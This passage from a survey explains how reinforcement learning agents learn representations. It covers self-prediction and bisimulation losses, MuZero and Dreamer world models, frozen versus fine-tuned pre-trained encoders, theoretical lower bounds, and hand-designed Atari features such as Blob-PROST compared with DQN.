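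Under further assumptions, including that transitions are equally likely in both directions, the rotation tends towards the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities. These are patterns over situations that one step of the environment rescales but doesn't otherwise change. The representation therefore tends to keep patterns that persist and drop noise that changes at random from step to step. *R2R2* (2026), a recent self-predictive method, starts from the same connection to eigenvectors.

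The leading pattern assigns the same number to every situation, because a constant is always perfectly predictable. The theorem therefore guarantees that features stay different from one another, but not that each is informative, and an encoder with only one feature could still end up with the constant. The loss also doesn't depend on the task, so self-prediction alone can preserve a clock in the corner of the screen, which is perfectly predictable, and drop a small object that matters.

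The slowly updated copy is a second safeguard. After each update, its weights move a small part of the way towards the encoder's:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\bar{\theta} + (1 - \tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the copy moves 1% of the way to the current encoder at each update, so the target changes slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. With $\tau = 0$, the copy is the current encoder behind a stop-gradient. The theory of Ni and colleagues makes no distinction between the two, but their experimental results differed. In the grid worlds, the slow copy preserved the rank of the representation. The rank fell with $\tau = 0$, and fell furthest without a stop-gradient. In the simulated walking robots, removing the stop-gradient reduced both rank and reward.

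Theoretical work on representation learning in general explains why the trick is delicate. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for one family of image models, that the collapsed encoder still has the lowest possible loss when the target has a stop-gradient, so the stop-gradient changes only the path that training takes. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) analyses that path in a simplified model and finds that a stop-gradient, together with an extra shared layer, lets training settle on solutions that keep different classes apart. Some methods instead add an explicit penalty, for example on features that are too correlated with one another.

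Echchahed and Castro report that the self-predictive method SPR did better than CURL on a test that allows about two hours of play per Atari game. Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks where rewards are rare. Their experiments did not include camera images.

### Training on distances between situations

Bisimulation can also serve as a training signal. The agent draws two pieces of past experience, measures how much their rewards differ and how far apart the next representations are likely to be, and adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two present representations matches the total:

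$$L_{\text{dist}} = \Big(\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert - \big[\,|r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, W(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_1), \hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_2))\,\big]\Big)^2$$

In theory this discards exactly the details that affect neither rewards nor what happens next, such as a moving background. It would also discard the clock in the corner, which self-prediction can keep.

The method works poorly when rewards are rare. While every sampled reward is zero, the target is only $\gamma$ times the distance between the next representations, and repeated updates can shrink all distances towards zero. Comparing every action also takes a lot of computation, so most methods compare what happens under the agent's current policy, but this can miss important differences. Suppose a ball is one row directly above the agent, and the agent stays half the time and moves away half the time. The agent's expected reward is zero whether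 the ball is red or ordinary, so the distance between the two situations is zero, even though the agent should take opposite actions in them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise how these methods define the reward gap and their fixed weighting of rewards against next situations. Their revision measures distances between situation-action pairs and adjusts the weighting during training. They report that it works well on two standard sets of simulated robot tasks. The policy-dependent version is still used, for example in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026).

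Results were less encouraging in the broadest test, in which Luo and colleagues compared five distance-based methods with simpler agents in 370 configurations of simulated control tasks, with distractions ranging from random numbers to natural videos. They measured how well an encoder ignored distractions by comparing $N$, the average distance between unrelated observations, with $P$, the average distance between observations that differ only in the distraction. Their score is $(N - P)/(N + P)$, so an encoder with $N = 3$ and $P = 1$ scores 0.5, and a perfect encoder scores 1.

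An encoder trained only on the distance loss filtered out some of the distraction, but less than one trained on self-prediction. SimSR, the best method on tasks with numerical inputs, owed much of its success to self-prediction and to normalisation, which rescales the representation. DBC, a common benchmark for distance-based methods, did worst overall. DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next representations and has no distance loss, performed about as well as SimSR once the researchers added a standard normalisation layer. On one task, turning a spinner with a robot finger, the layer raised DeepMDP's score from 327 to 955 out of 1,000. Many earlier papers tested their methods against greyscale video backgrounds, which turned out to be hardly more difficult than plain ones.

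### World models that plan inside the representation

An agent whose world model, or learned simulation, works on representations can predict the consequences of its actions without generating images.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into an internal state. A dynamics function takes that state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A prediction function takes any internal state and estimates which moves are promising and how much return to expect. A search uses all three to explore imagined sequences of actions, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

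To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of past play and feeds the real actions through the dynamics function for $K = 5$ steps. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The targets are the observed reward $u$, the return $z$ (the final result in a board game) and the search's move probabilities $\pi$. The last term keeps the weights small. Nothing in the loss requires the internal state to resemble the screen or the true state of the game, so MuZero can discard whatever doesn't help it predict rewards, values and moves. Grimm and colleagues say value equivalence explains MuZero's success, along with others. They also prove that fitting transitions as closely as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one of the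 same size exists, so accurate simulation isn't always the best use of a small network.

MuZero played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent, and it used about half as much experience. Its encoder learns from reward, value and move targets, so it has little to learn from when rewards are rare. The original version also treated the environment as deterministic. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations per move did not improve scores further, perhaps because the model was inaccurate.

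Dreamer, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, takes the opposite approach and learns mostly by reconstruction. An encoder turns each image $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary $h_t$ of the past. The model's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

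$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t)$$

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q)\,\Vert\,p]\big) \qquad L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[q\,\Vert\,\text{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The prediction loss trains the model to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. They compare $q$, the distribution of codes that the encoder produces after seeing the image, with $p$, the model's forecast before seeing it. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ improves the forecast, while $L_{\text{rep}}$, with a smaller weight, makes the codes easier to forecast. Together they could cause collapse again, by producing codes that are easy to forecast only because they contain no information. Dreamer therefore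 ignores either loss once it falls below 1.

The agent then learns its behaviour from imagined experience. The model starts from real past situations and generates 16-step sequences of codes. One network chooses actions, and another estimates their value.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that Dreamer, using a single set of settings, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human data or a staged series of easier tasks. They tested which signals mattered by stopping either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from training the representation, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

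Researchers have since tried to remove the decoder without losing that performance. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replace reconstruction with a prediction of the next image's embedding, the output of the first part of the encoder. They put a stop-gradient on the target and, following the theory of Tang and colleagues, train the predictors at a higher learning rate. They tested it on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements:

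| Agent | Main signal for the representation | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | predicts the next embedding | 16.2% |
| Dreamer | reconstructs the image | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no reward signal to the representation | predicts the next embedding | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | predicts the action and value | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no $L_{\text{dyn}}$ or $L_{\text{rep}}$ | predicts the next embedding | 6.3% |
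| DreamerPro | compares altered images | 4.7% |
| Dreamer, no reconstruction | code forecasts, reward and episode end | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two is within the noise, and Dreamer collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. The bottom row shows how little the model learns when reconstruction is removed and not replaced. One benchmark isn't enough to determine which signal is better, but *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) supports the same idea. Its decoder-free agent performed better on navigation tasks that require long memory and matched strong existing agents on simulated robot control.

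Reconstruction is still common. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) builds on three recent Dreamer designs and describes the model as learning its codes through a reconstruction objective.

### Proposing features and testing them

All these methods adjust the weights of a network whose size stays fixed. Generate and test instead treats features as candidates that the agent can add and remove. Sutton's OaK plan relies on a version of this but has yet to produce experimental results. A simple form works as follows:

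1. The agent creates a new feature with random input weights, and gives it an output weight of zero so that it doesn't disturb existing predictions.
2. Ordinary training on the prediction error adjusts the output weight.
3. The agent scores each feature, for instance by the size of its output weight times its average activity.
4. Once a feature has had enough time to prove itself, the agent may replace it if it has one of the lowest scores.

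The score discards features that contribute little to current predictions, including features that the agent might need later. It can also reject a feature that helps only in combination with another feature the agent doesn't have yet. Suppose the ball is one row up and the paddle stays still. Half the balls are directly overhead and, independently, half are red. Catching an ordinary ball or missing a red one earns +1, and the other two outcomes earn −1. A linear value function that uses only whether the ball is overhead always predicts 0, with an average squared error of 1. Adding the feature "red" doesn't reduce the error, because red balls earn +1 and −1 equally often, so an agent that tested "red" first would discard it. Adding "red and overhead" first halves the error, and then adding "red" removes the rest.

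Gradient-based training, which Dreamer and MuZero both use, is less wasteful than random search because it improves a poor feature instead of replacing it. Researchers also replace little-used features, but to keep a network able to learn during long training.

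## Should the representation be trained with the behaviour or before it?

Most of the agents described so far train their encoder while they learn to act. Joint training has a difficulty that image recognition doesn't have, because the agent's behaviour determines which observations the encoder trains on. Suppose an agent in the catching game makes a few lucky catches in the leftmost column and learns to stay there. It now meets only 25 of the 125 situations, so its encoder doesn't train on boards where the paddle is elsewhere. If the agent does move, it has to judge the new situations with features trained on the old ones. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, in which an agent needs an accurate encoder to explore but has to explore to get one.

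Training the encoder together with the behaviour also disturbs what the behaviour has learned. In the one-weight network that learned from reward alone, a single update on the observation $x = 1$ moved the encoder weight from 0.5 to 0.55. This changed the feature for $x = 2$ from 1.0 to 1.1, although the update never used that observation. The rest of the network now receives 1.1 for $x = 2$, but anything it had learned about that observation was based on 1.0. A real encoder has millions of weights and changes at every update, so the inputs the behaviour learns from keep changing.

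### Shared, decoupled and pre-trained encoders

With a shared loss, the reward signal and any auxiliary tasks all adjust the encoder together. Decoupled training keeps the same stream of experience but blocks the reward signal with a stop-gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}(\phi_\theta) \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{RL}}\big(\text{sg}(\phi_\theta(o)),\, w\big)$$

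Here $\theta$ are the encoder's weights, $w$ the weights of the behaviour and $\alpha$ the step size. An agent that rarely receives rewards can still learn features this way, but the features keep changing, and the encoder gets no information about the task.

If engineers freeze a pre-trained encoder, it always represents the same observation in the same way, but the agent can't recover anything the encoder discards. They can instead fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train it during the task, usually in small steps. The encoder can then adapt to the task, but the representation shifts somewhat while the agent learns its behaviour.

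### Random features as a baseline

Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, trained encoders in advance on simple robot tasks. A wheeled robot or a robot arm had to reach a randomly placed target, earning +1 for reaching it, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A robot acting at random first collected 20,000 samples, from which the encoder learned to turn each image into 200 numbers. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then learned the behaviour from those numbers.

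Their encoders combined image reconstruction, reward prediction and an inverse model. One version trained all 200 numbers on all three losses. The other reserved two numbers for the inverse model, which needs to know where the robot is, and used the remaining 198 for reconstruction and reward. The comparison also included random features, which come from an encoder whose weights stay at their random starting values. These are the mean rewards per episode at the end of training:

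| What the behaviour learns from | 1D navigation | 2D navigation | Robot arm | Simulated omnidirectional robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 211.6 | 234.4 | 4.2 | 243.7 |
| Images, joint training | 215.7 | 231.5 | 2.6 | 185.2 |
| Random features | 211.9 | 208.0 | 4.1 | 201.5 |
| Reconstruction only | 188.8 | 192.6 | 3.4 | 230.3 |
| Three losses, shared numbers | 216.3 | 183.6 | 2.9 | 216.8 |
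| Three losses, split numbers | 205.1 | 232.1 | 3.7 | 237.8 |

The split encoder did about as well as joint training or better, and on the omnidirectional robot it came close to the agent that knew the true positions. Splitting helped because the losses otherwise compete for the same features. When the losses shared features on that robot, the features correlated at about 0.95 with the robot's coordinates but only about 0.2 with the target's. Splitting raised the target correlations to 0.61 and 0.73.

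More surprisingly, random features beat joint training on the arm and the omnidirectional robot, and beat the reconstruction encoder on three tasks out of four. A random encoder mixes up the image without selecting for any particular information, but in a simple scene 200 such mixtures can preserve the positions well enough for the behaviour to be learned from them. A learned encoder that beats joint training may therefore do so because it provides fixed, compact inputs, and only a comparison with random features can show whether its training helped.

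These tasks suit encoders trained in advance. The target and the robot are always in view, so random movements cover nearly everything that matters. In a game where the important scenes come only after skilled play, 20,000 random samples would miss them.

### An encoder that never sees the reward

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by training the encoder on the agent's current experience and blocking only the reward signal. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast, uses a contrastive loss in which the positive example is an observation from a few steps later, with both images shifted slightly at random. Earlier attempts to detach the encoder in this way had made agents perform worse.

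The detached encoder did about as well as joint training or better on all six simulated control tasks. In Atari it did about as well in five of the eight games but did worse in others, especially Breakout and Space Invaders. In those games the contrastive loss worked better as an auxiliary task alongside the reward signal.

The method helped most where rewards were rare. In a laser-tag game, a randomly acting agent often sees its opponents but almost never tags one. The jointly trained agent stayed at an average score of zero, while the agent with the detached encoder learned what opponents look like before it had scored. In a maze where the agent rarely saw the goal, the detached encoder at first did slightly worse than joint training. It overtook joint training only after it was trained more often on stretches of play with large rewards. The reward therefore still influenced the encoder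 through the choice of training data, although it was never part of the encoder's loss.

Stooke and colleagues also tested frozen encoders. They trained one on demonstrations from four control tasks, and after only 20,000 updates it worked as well as joint training or better in four other tasks. The same experiment across eight Atari games gave mixed results, which is not surprising because the games look so different. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, so producing them had already required some training on those tasks.

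### Pre-trained vision against a stronger baseline

By 2022, several groups had reported that agents using frozen encoders trained on large image and video collections outperformed agents trained from scratch. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, suspected that the scratch agents in those comparisons were weak. They reused the original experiments, which covered 17 tasks in simulation and on a real robot, and gave the scratch agent a small convolutional network, adding only random shifts of the training images. They compared it with agents using PVR, trained on ImageNet photographs; MVP, trained on 700,000 frames of people handling objects; and R3M, trained on 3,500 hours of first-person video.

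The shifts closed most of the gap between the scratch agent and the best frozen encoder. In a simulated task with a robot hand and a pen, where the policy learned by imitating 100 demonstrations, the scratch agent succeeded 22% of the time without shifts and 75% with them, compared with 81% for the best frozen encoder. On a real robot that had to pick up an object, the scratch agent with shifts succeeded 55% of the time and the best frozen encoder 35%, though with only 20 trials for each of two training runs. Using the best of the three encoders for each task favoured pre-training.

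Fine-tuning helped only when combined with the same shifts. On the robot hand tasks, R3M scored 64% frozen, 56% after fine-tuning without shifts and 81% after fine-tuning with them, compared with 63% for learning from scratch. PVR improved in a similar way. MVP, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), got worse after fine-tuning with or without shifts. When data is scarce, fine-tuning can remove the features that made an encoder useful.

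The clearest advantage of freezing the encoder was faster training. Each training step took 0.003 seconds with a frozen encoder and 0.263 seconds for the agent trained from scratch, because a frozen encoder has to process the demonstrations only once. But the larger encoders were slower when the robot acted. Hansen and colleagues conjectured that the benchmarks were too visually simple for pre-training to help, since the agents saw the same scenes in testing as in training.

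In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) then tested agents that learn a world model. They put frozen encoders into Dreamer and into TD-MPC2, which plans inside its representation without reconstructing images. A single trainable linear layer connected each encoder to the agent. The ten tasks varied in colours, object sizes and positions. The agents trained on 80% of the variations and were tested on the rest.

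In most cases, learning from scratch was at least as fast as using the pre-trained encoders, and it did better on average on the unseen variations. Even encoders trained on images from the same tasks did worse. The researchers looked for the cause in the agents' world models on a pendulum task. Agents that predicted rewards badly tended to score badly (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next representation had little relation to the score (−0.22). This fits how the encoders were trained, since photographs don't show which details will earn a reward, and a frozen encoder can't be corrected afterwards.

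### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly tested agents on kinds of scene change they never met in training. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that Schneider's agents had already seen colours and sizes vary, so the test only changed them to new values. They trained Dreamer to pick up objects from a table and to drive a simulated car in clear weather. Then they tested it with a table of darker wood, which it had never seen, and on driving at night in fog and rain.

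Under the severe changes, agents with pre-trained encoders did much better than the agent that learned from scratch. Jones and colleagues compared frozen encoders, full fine-tuning, and fine-tuning of only the last quarter of the layers. Partial fine-tuning performed best on average under the most extreme changes, and encoders that retained more of their original training tended to generalise better. But pre-training did not make the agents learn faster, because learning to process images was not the bottleneck. Even in the agent trained from scratch, the part of the world model that reconstructs images settled within 25,000 steps, while the part that predicts what happens next needed about 150,000.

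In November 2026, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, reported the most controlled test so far. Agents learned to find a named object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. The researchers then changed the house's appearance but kept the floor plan, the object positions and the starting points. They trained each type of agent 25 times, for 300,000 steps each time, and measured the share of successful searches:

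| Agent | Encoder | Training house | After all appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | joint | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO with colour changes in training | joint | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| PPO | frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO | frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO | frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Dreamer | joint | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2 | joint | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 | frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

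MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are image encoders that learned without labels. In the training house, it made almost no difference whether the encoder was trained jointly or frozen, and that result alone would agree with Hansen and colleagues. After the changes, the choice of pre-trained encoder mattered more than whether it was frozen, since PPO with MAE did slightly worse than PPO with joint training. Dreamer scored lower in the training house partly because five runs never learned the task.

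When the researchers replaced only the goal object with another of the same kind, which altered few pixels, jointly trained PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.58, while the agents with frozen encoders kept at least 0.82. PPO had learned to recognise one particular bed, because that was enough to earn the reward in its training house.

TD-MPC2 succeeded with frozen DINOv2, which conflicts with Schneider's finding that frozen encoders don't help agents that learn a world model. Srivastava and colleagues suggest three explanations: the variations Schneider tested were present in training, the simulated scenes differed from the indoor scenes of the newer test, and a single linear layer may have been too narrow a connection. The third is the weakest, since Jones and colleagues also used a linear layer and still found a benefit. None of the experiments distinguishes between the other two.

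For robots that learn by imitation, there is now a strong case for fine-tuning a pre-trained encoder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a policy with 49 million weights and varied only its encoder. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, the policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder. Freezing that encoder reduced success to 77.2%. An identical network that started from random weights and trained jointly reached 78.1%, so pre-training hardly helped without fine-tuning. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports that freezing the vision encoder also hurt a much larger robot policy built on a vision-language model, cutting its success in simulation by 40%.

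Two features of these tests limit how far their results generalise. First, LIBERO's test scenes resemble the demonstrations, so the tests can't show whether fine-tuning reduces robustness, and it was on robustness that Jones and colleagues found partial fine-tuning better than full. Second, imitation removes half of the original difficulty, because the demonstrations stay the same however the encoder changes, so a bad encoder can't lead the agent to collect bad data.

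Pre-training also did better in *ViBe* (2026), where a simulated humanoid learned by reinforcement learning to turn a cube until a requested face pointed upwards. Each of three pre-trained encoders beat a convolutional network trained from scratch for the same number of updates. The three performed similarly, with a standard deviation of 2.8%, so the details of pre-training mattered much less here than in the simulated houses.

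Some newer systems freeze a large encoder and train a predictor on its features. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares frozen image and video encoders, using the same predictor and action network with each. The encoder provides both the representation of the present and the prediction target. Freezing it keeps the target from collapsing to a constant, but also prevents training from correcting the encoder.

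### Is a good representation enough?

Jones's finding that better vision did not speed up learning has a counterpart in theory. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, imagined an agent that receives good features for free. "Good" means that a weighted sum of the $d$ features predicts the optimal action value everywhere to within a small error $\delta$:

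$$\big|Q^*(s,a) - \theta_h \cdot \phi(s,a)\big| \le \delta$$

The weights $\theta_h$ may differ from step to step. Du and colleagues proved that if $\delta$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, the number of episodes the agent needs may grow exponentially with $H$.

The proof uses a maze in which every fork offers two paths. After 20 successive forks there are 1,048,576 ends, one of which holds a reward of 1. At each step, the one position that leads to the reward has a value of 1, and every other position has a value of 0.

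We can give each position its own vector of 12,000 numbers as features, with the vectors nearly perpendicular to one another. By a standard lemma, 12,000 dimensions have room for over three million vectors of length 1 in which the dot product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights at each step equal the features of the correct position, the prediction is exactly 1 there and within 0.1 of zero everywhere else. These are good features by the usual standard, but they would fit just as well whichever end held the reward, so they don't help the agent find it. On average it has to try about half a million ends, even if it knows the map.

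The result depends on two assumptions, that the features are only approximately right and that the reward can be hidden in a single place. Wen and Van Roy showed earlier that if the prediction is exact and nothing in the environment is random, the agent needs only a modest number of episodes. It can then work out the value of an untried position from the values of others, as long as the untried position's features are a weighted sum of theirs. Small errors ruin this inference because they can add up over many features.

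Du and colleagues left open whether exact features are enough when events are partly random. In 2020, Weisz and colleagues showed that they are not, for environments with a very large number of actions. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) then showed that learning can take exponentially long even if the best action is always clearly better than the second best. With such a gap, the problem becomes tractable if the agent can restart from any situation, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

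Features do help when they describe more than values. In a linear Markov decision process, a weighted sum of the features gives the probabilities of what happens next as well as the rewards. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) notes that the amount of experience an agent needs in this setting hardly depends on the number of situations or actions. Expert demonstrations also help. Du and colleagues point out that an agent imitating an expert needs only a modest number of them if a weighted sum of the features can select the best actions. This is another reason to expect pre-trained vision to help more with imitation than with trial and error.

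### Adding representation learning to an existing algorithm

Du's agent has its features from the start, but Amortila and colleagues asked what happens when the agent must find them. In their setting, each observation determines a hidden state, much as an image of the catching board determines the positions of ball and paddle. The agent doesn't know the correct encoder but has a list of $N$ candidates that includes it. Suppose some algorithm learns quickly when it can see the hidden state. Representation learning is modular if an agent that sees only images can do nearly as well, using an amount of extra data that grows only with $\log N$. That is roughly the amount needed to choose among $N$ candidates when someone supplies the right answers.

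In general, this is impossible. Imagine 1,024 trees, each with ten forks in a row and therefore 1,024 leaves. The agent starts in a random tree and earns a reward only if it reaches the leaf with the same number as the tree. An agent that can see the number has nothing to learn. But suppose every observation shows the tree's number shifted by the same unknown amount, so that tree 300 always appears as 317. There are 1,024 possible shifts, and a failed attempt rules out only one of them. Amortila and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the number of trees, even though the agent knows everything about the environment except the shift. The agent can't quickly escape the circle described at the start of this section, because it learns very little about its encoder until it succeeds.

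Modular learning is possible when the hidden environment can't send the agent to too many separate places. Formally, there must be one distribution $\mu$ over next states and a moderate number $C$ such that, for every state and action at a given step,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) \le C\,\mu(s').$$

In the catching game, $C$ is at most 125, the number of situations. In the trees, the agent's choices can lead with certainty to any of more than a million leaves, so $C$ is more than a million and the guarantee becomes useless.

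It is also possible when someone reveals the true hidden states after each training episode, a form of privileged information. In the trees, a single episode then settles the shift. The general algorithm works in $T$ rounds. In each round it fixes an encoder, starts the behaviour-learning algorithm afresh, runs it for $K$ episodes, and uses the revealed states to improve the encoder for the next round. Its expected shortfall from the best possible reward satisfies

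$$\text{Risk}_{\text{images}} \le \text{Risk}_{\text{true states}}(K) + \frac{2K}{T}\,\text{Est}(T),$$

where $\text{Est}(T)$ bounds the encoder's total mistakes and grows roughly with $H \log N$. With enough rounds, the second term shrinks towards zero and the agent does about as well as if it had seen the true states. Within a round the encoder stands still, so the behaviour never has to learn from moving inputs. Between rounds the encoder learns from what the latest behaviour saw. The price is that the behaviour starts again from nothing each time, which deep reinforcement learning systems rarely do.

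When the states are not revealed, Amortila and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for agents that learn to predict their own next representation, if the agents' models can express those predictions. Modular learning is impossible in the worst case if the agent knows only that some grouping of hidden states preserves the optimal action values, the least demanding of the three levels that Ni and colleagues describe. Whether it is possible when the grouping is a bisimulation, which also preserves rewards and transitions, is still an open question.

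## What happened in games when learned and hand-designed representations were compared?

Theoretical results of this kind describe worst cases. Games provide the longest record of what happens in practice, because scores are easy to measure and researchers have tried both kinds of representation on the same games. On Atari video games, a network that learned its features outscored hand-designed features, but an improved hand-designed set later came close to matching it. In Go, a program given only the positions of the stones surpassed one that also received hand-designed features, but the two programs differed in other ways.

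### Written features for Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play dozens of games made for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The program receives images of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Researchers wanted one method that could learn any of the games, so they wrote features that described the screen instead of game-specific ones, such as the ball's position in Pong. They then trained a weighted sum of these features.

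The simplest set, Basic, divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and has one yes/no feature for each combination of tile and colour, 28,672 in all. One feature might record whether the top left tile contains a red pixel. Another set, BASS, adds pairs of Basic features, such as red in one tile and yellow in another. Using all 128 colours would produce more than 800 million pairs, so its designers cut the palette to 8. A third set, DISCO, tries to find objects on the screen and work out their positions and velocities.

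Talvitie and Bowling (2015), in *Pairwise Relative Offset Features for Atari 2600 Games*, added features that record whether two colours appear at a particular offset from each other anywhere on the screen, for example yellow three tiles below red. In the catching game, with one colour for the ball and one for the paddle, there are 45 possible offsets, which match the 45 combinations of height and offset that a designer who knew the rules would write. The offset features also work for red balls, because the offsets from red to the paddle are separate features. They work less well for the ball that drifts only in columns 1 and 2, because none of them combines the column with the offset.

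These features scored higher than the four other sets in 33 of more than 50 games. In Road Runner they averaged 10,992 points, while the next best set averaged 68. They did worst of all in Pong, although the offset between ball and paddle matters most in that game. Talvitie and Bowling suspected that the agent confused the paddles with the score display, which has the same colours.

### What DQN's designers built in

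Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that games researchers used to consider neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful. That changed in 2013, when the AI company DeepMind introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN). It takes the four most recent screens, passes them through three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and learns action values by Q-learning. The encoder therefore learns only from the reward signal. In the 2015 version, DQN reached at least 75% of a human player's score in 29 of 49 games, far more than any earlier agent.

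Many people assumed that the network had discovered clever features for each game. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the success came from the network's structure instead. They identified three assumptions:

- **Position matters less than arrangement.** Thanks to convolution, the network can respond to "a bullet is near an alien" wherever it happens.
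- **The recent past matters.** DQN sees four screens at a time, so it can tell which way things are moving.
- **Objects are small patches of pixels.** Small detectors suit the simple graphics of early video games.

Liang and colleagues then added each assumption in turn to a fixed list of features. A standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), learned only the weights, one per feature for each action.

### Three additions to the feature list

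The first set, B-PROS, combined Basic with Talvitie and Bowling's relative offset features, without the duplicates, for 6.9 million features in total. It beat all four older sets in 41 of 53 games. It also won at Pong, by 20 points to 15 on average. Essentially the same features had failed at Pong before, so the colour of the score display can't have been the whole problem. The training settings had changed, including the share of random actions, which fell from 5% to 1%. A hand-designed representation may therefore do poorly because of the training settings.

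The second addition, B-PROST, introduces features that record whether one colour is at a certain offset from where another colour was five frames earlier. In Pong, this shows whether the ball is approaching or moving away. The set grew to 20.6 million features, and B-PROST beat B-PROS in 40 of 49 games.

Basic features treat each coloured tile separately, so they represent an object that covers three tiles as three things. Blob-PROST, which came last, groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a blob and records only the position of its centre, on a finer grid of 40 by 30 tiles. Pixels count as neighbours if they lie in the same 6-by-6 square, so that small gaps don't split an object. Blob-PROST has 114,702,400 possible features, most of which never occur. A frame contains between 6 blobs (in Pong) and 412 (in Battle Zone), so few features are active at once.

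Average scores after 200 million frames of training show that the additions helped in most games, but not in all:

| Game | Offsets (B-PROS) | Plus two time steps (B-PROST) | Plus blobs (Blob-PROST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (winning margin) | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 34.9 | 207.7 | 257.0 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 |
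| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

Replacing tiles with blobs halved the score in Asterix, perhaps because the grouping merged separate objects. A network could have adjusted its detectors for that game, but Blob-PROST uses the same 6-by-6 grouping rule in every game.

### Twenty-four runs against one

Liang and colleagues ran Blob-PROST 24 times on each of the 49 games. They had to use rough measures to compare it with DQN, because DeepMind had reported only one DQN training run per game, too few for a proper statistical test. On average, 41% of Blob-PROST's runs beat DQN's reported score, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two methods were equally good. Blob-PROST's middle run beat DQN in 21 games and was not significantly behind in three more. Its best run won in 32 games, but comparing the best of 24 runs with a single run favours Blob-PROST. Its middle run reached 75% of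 the human score in 20 games, compared with 29 for DQN. Liang and colleagues judged that Blob-PROST was competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

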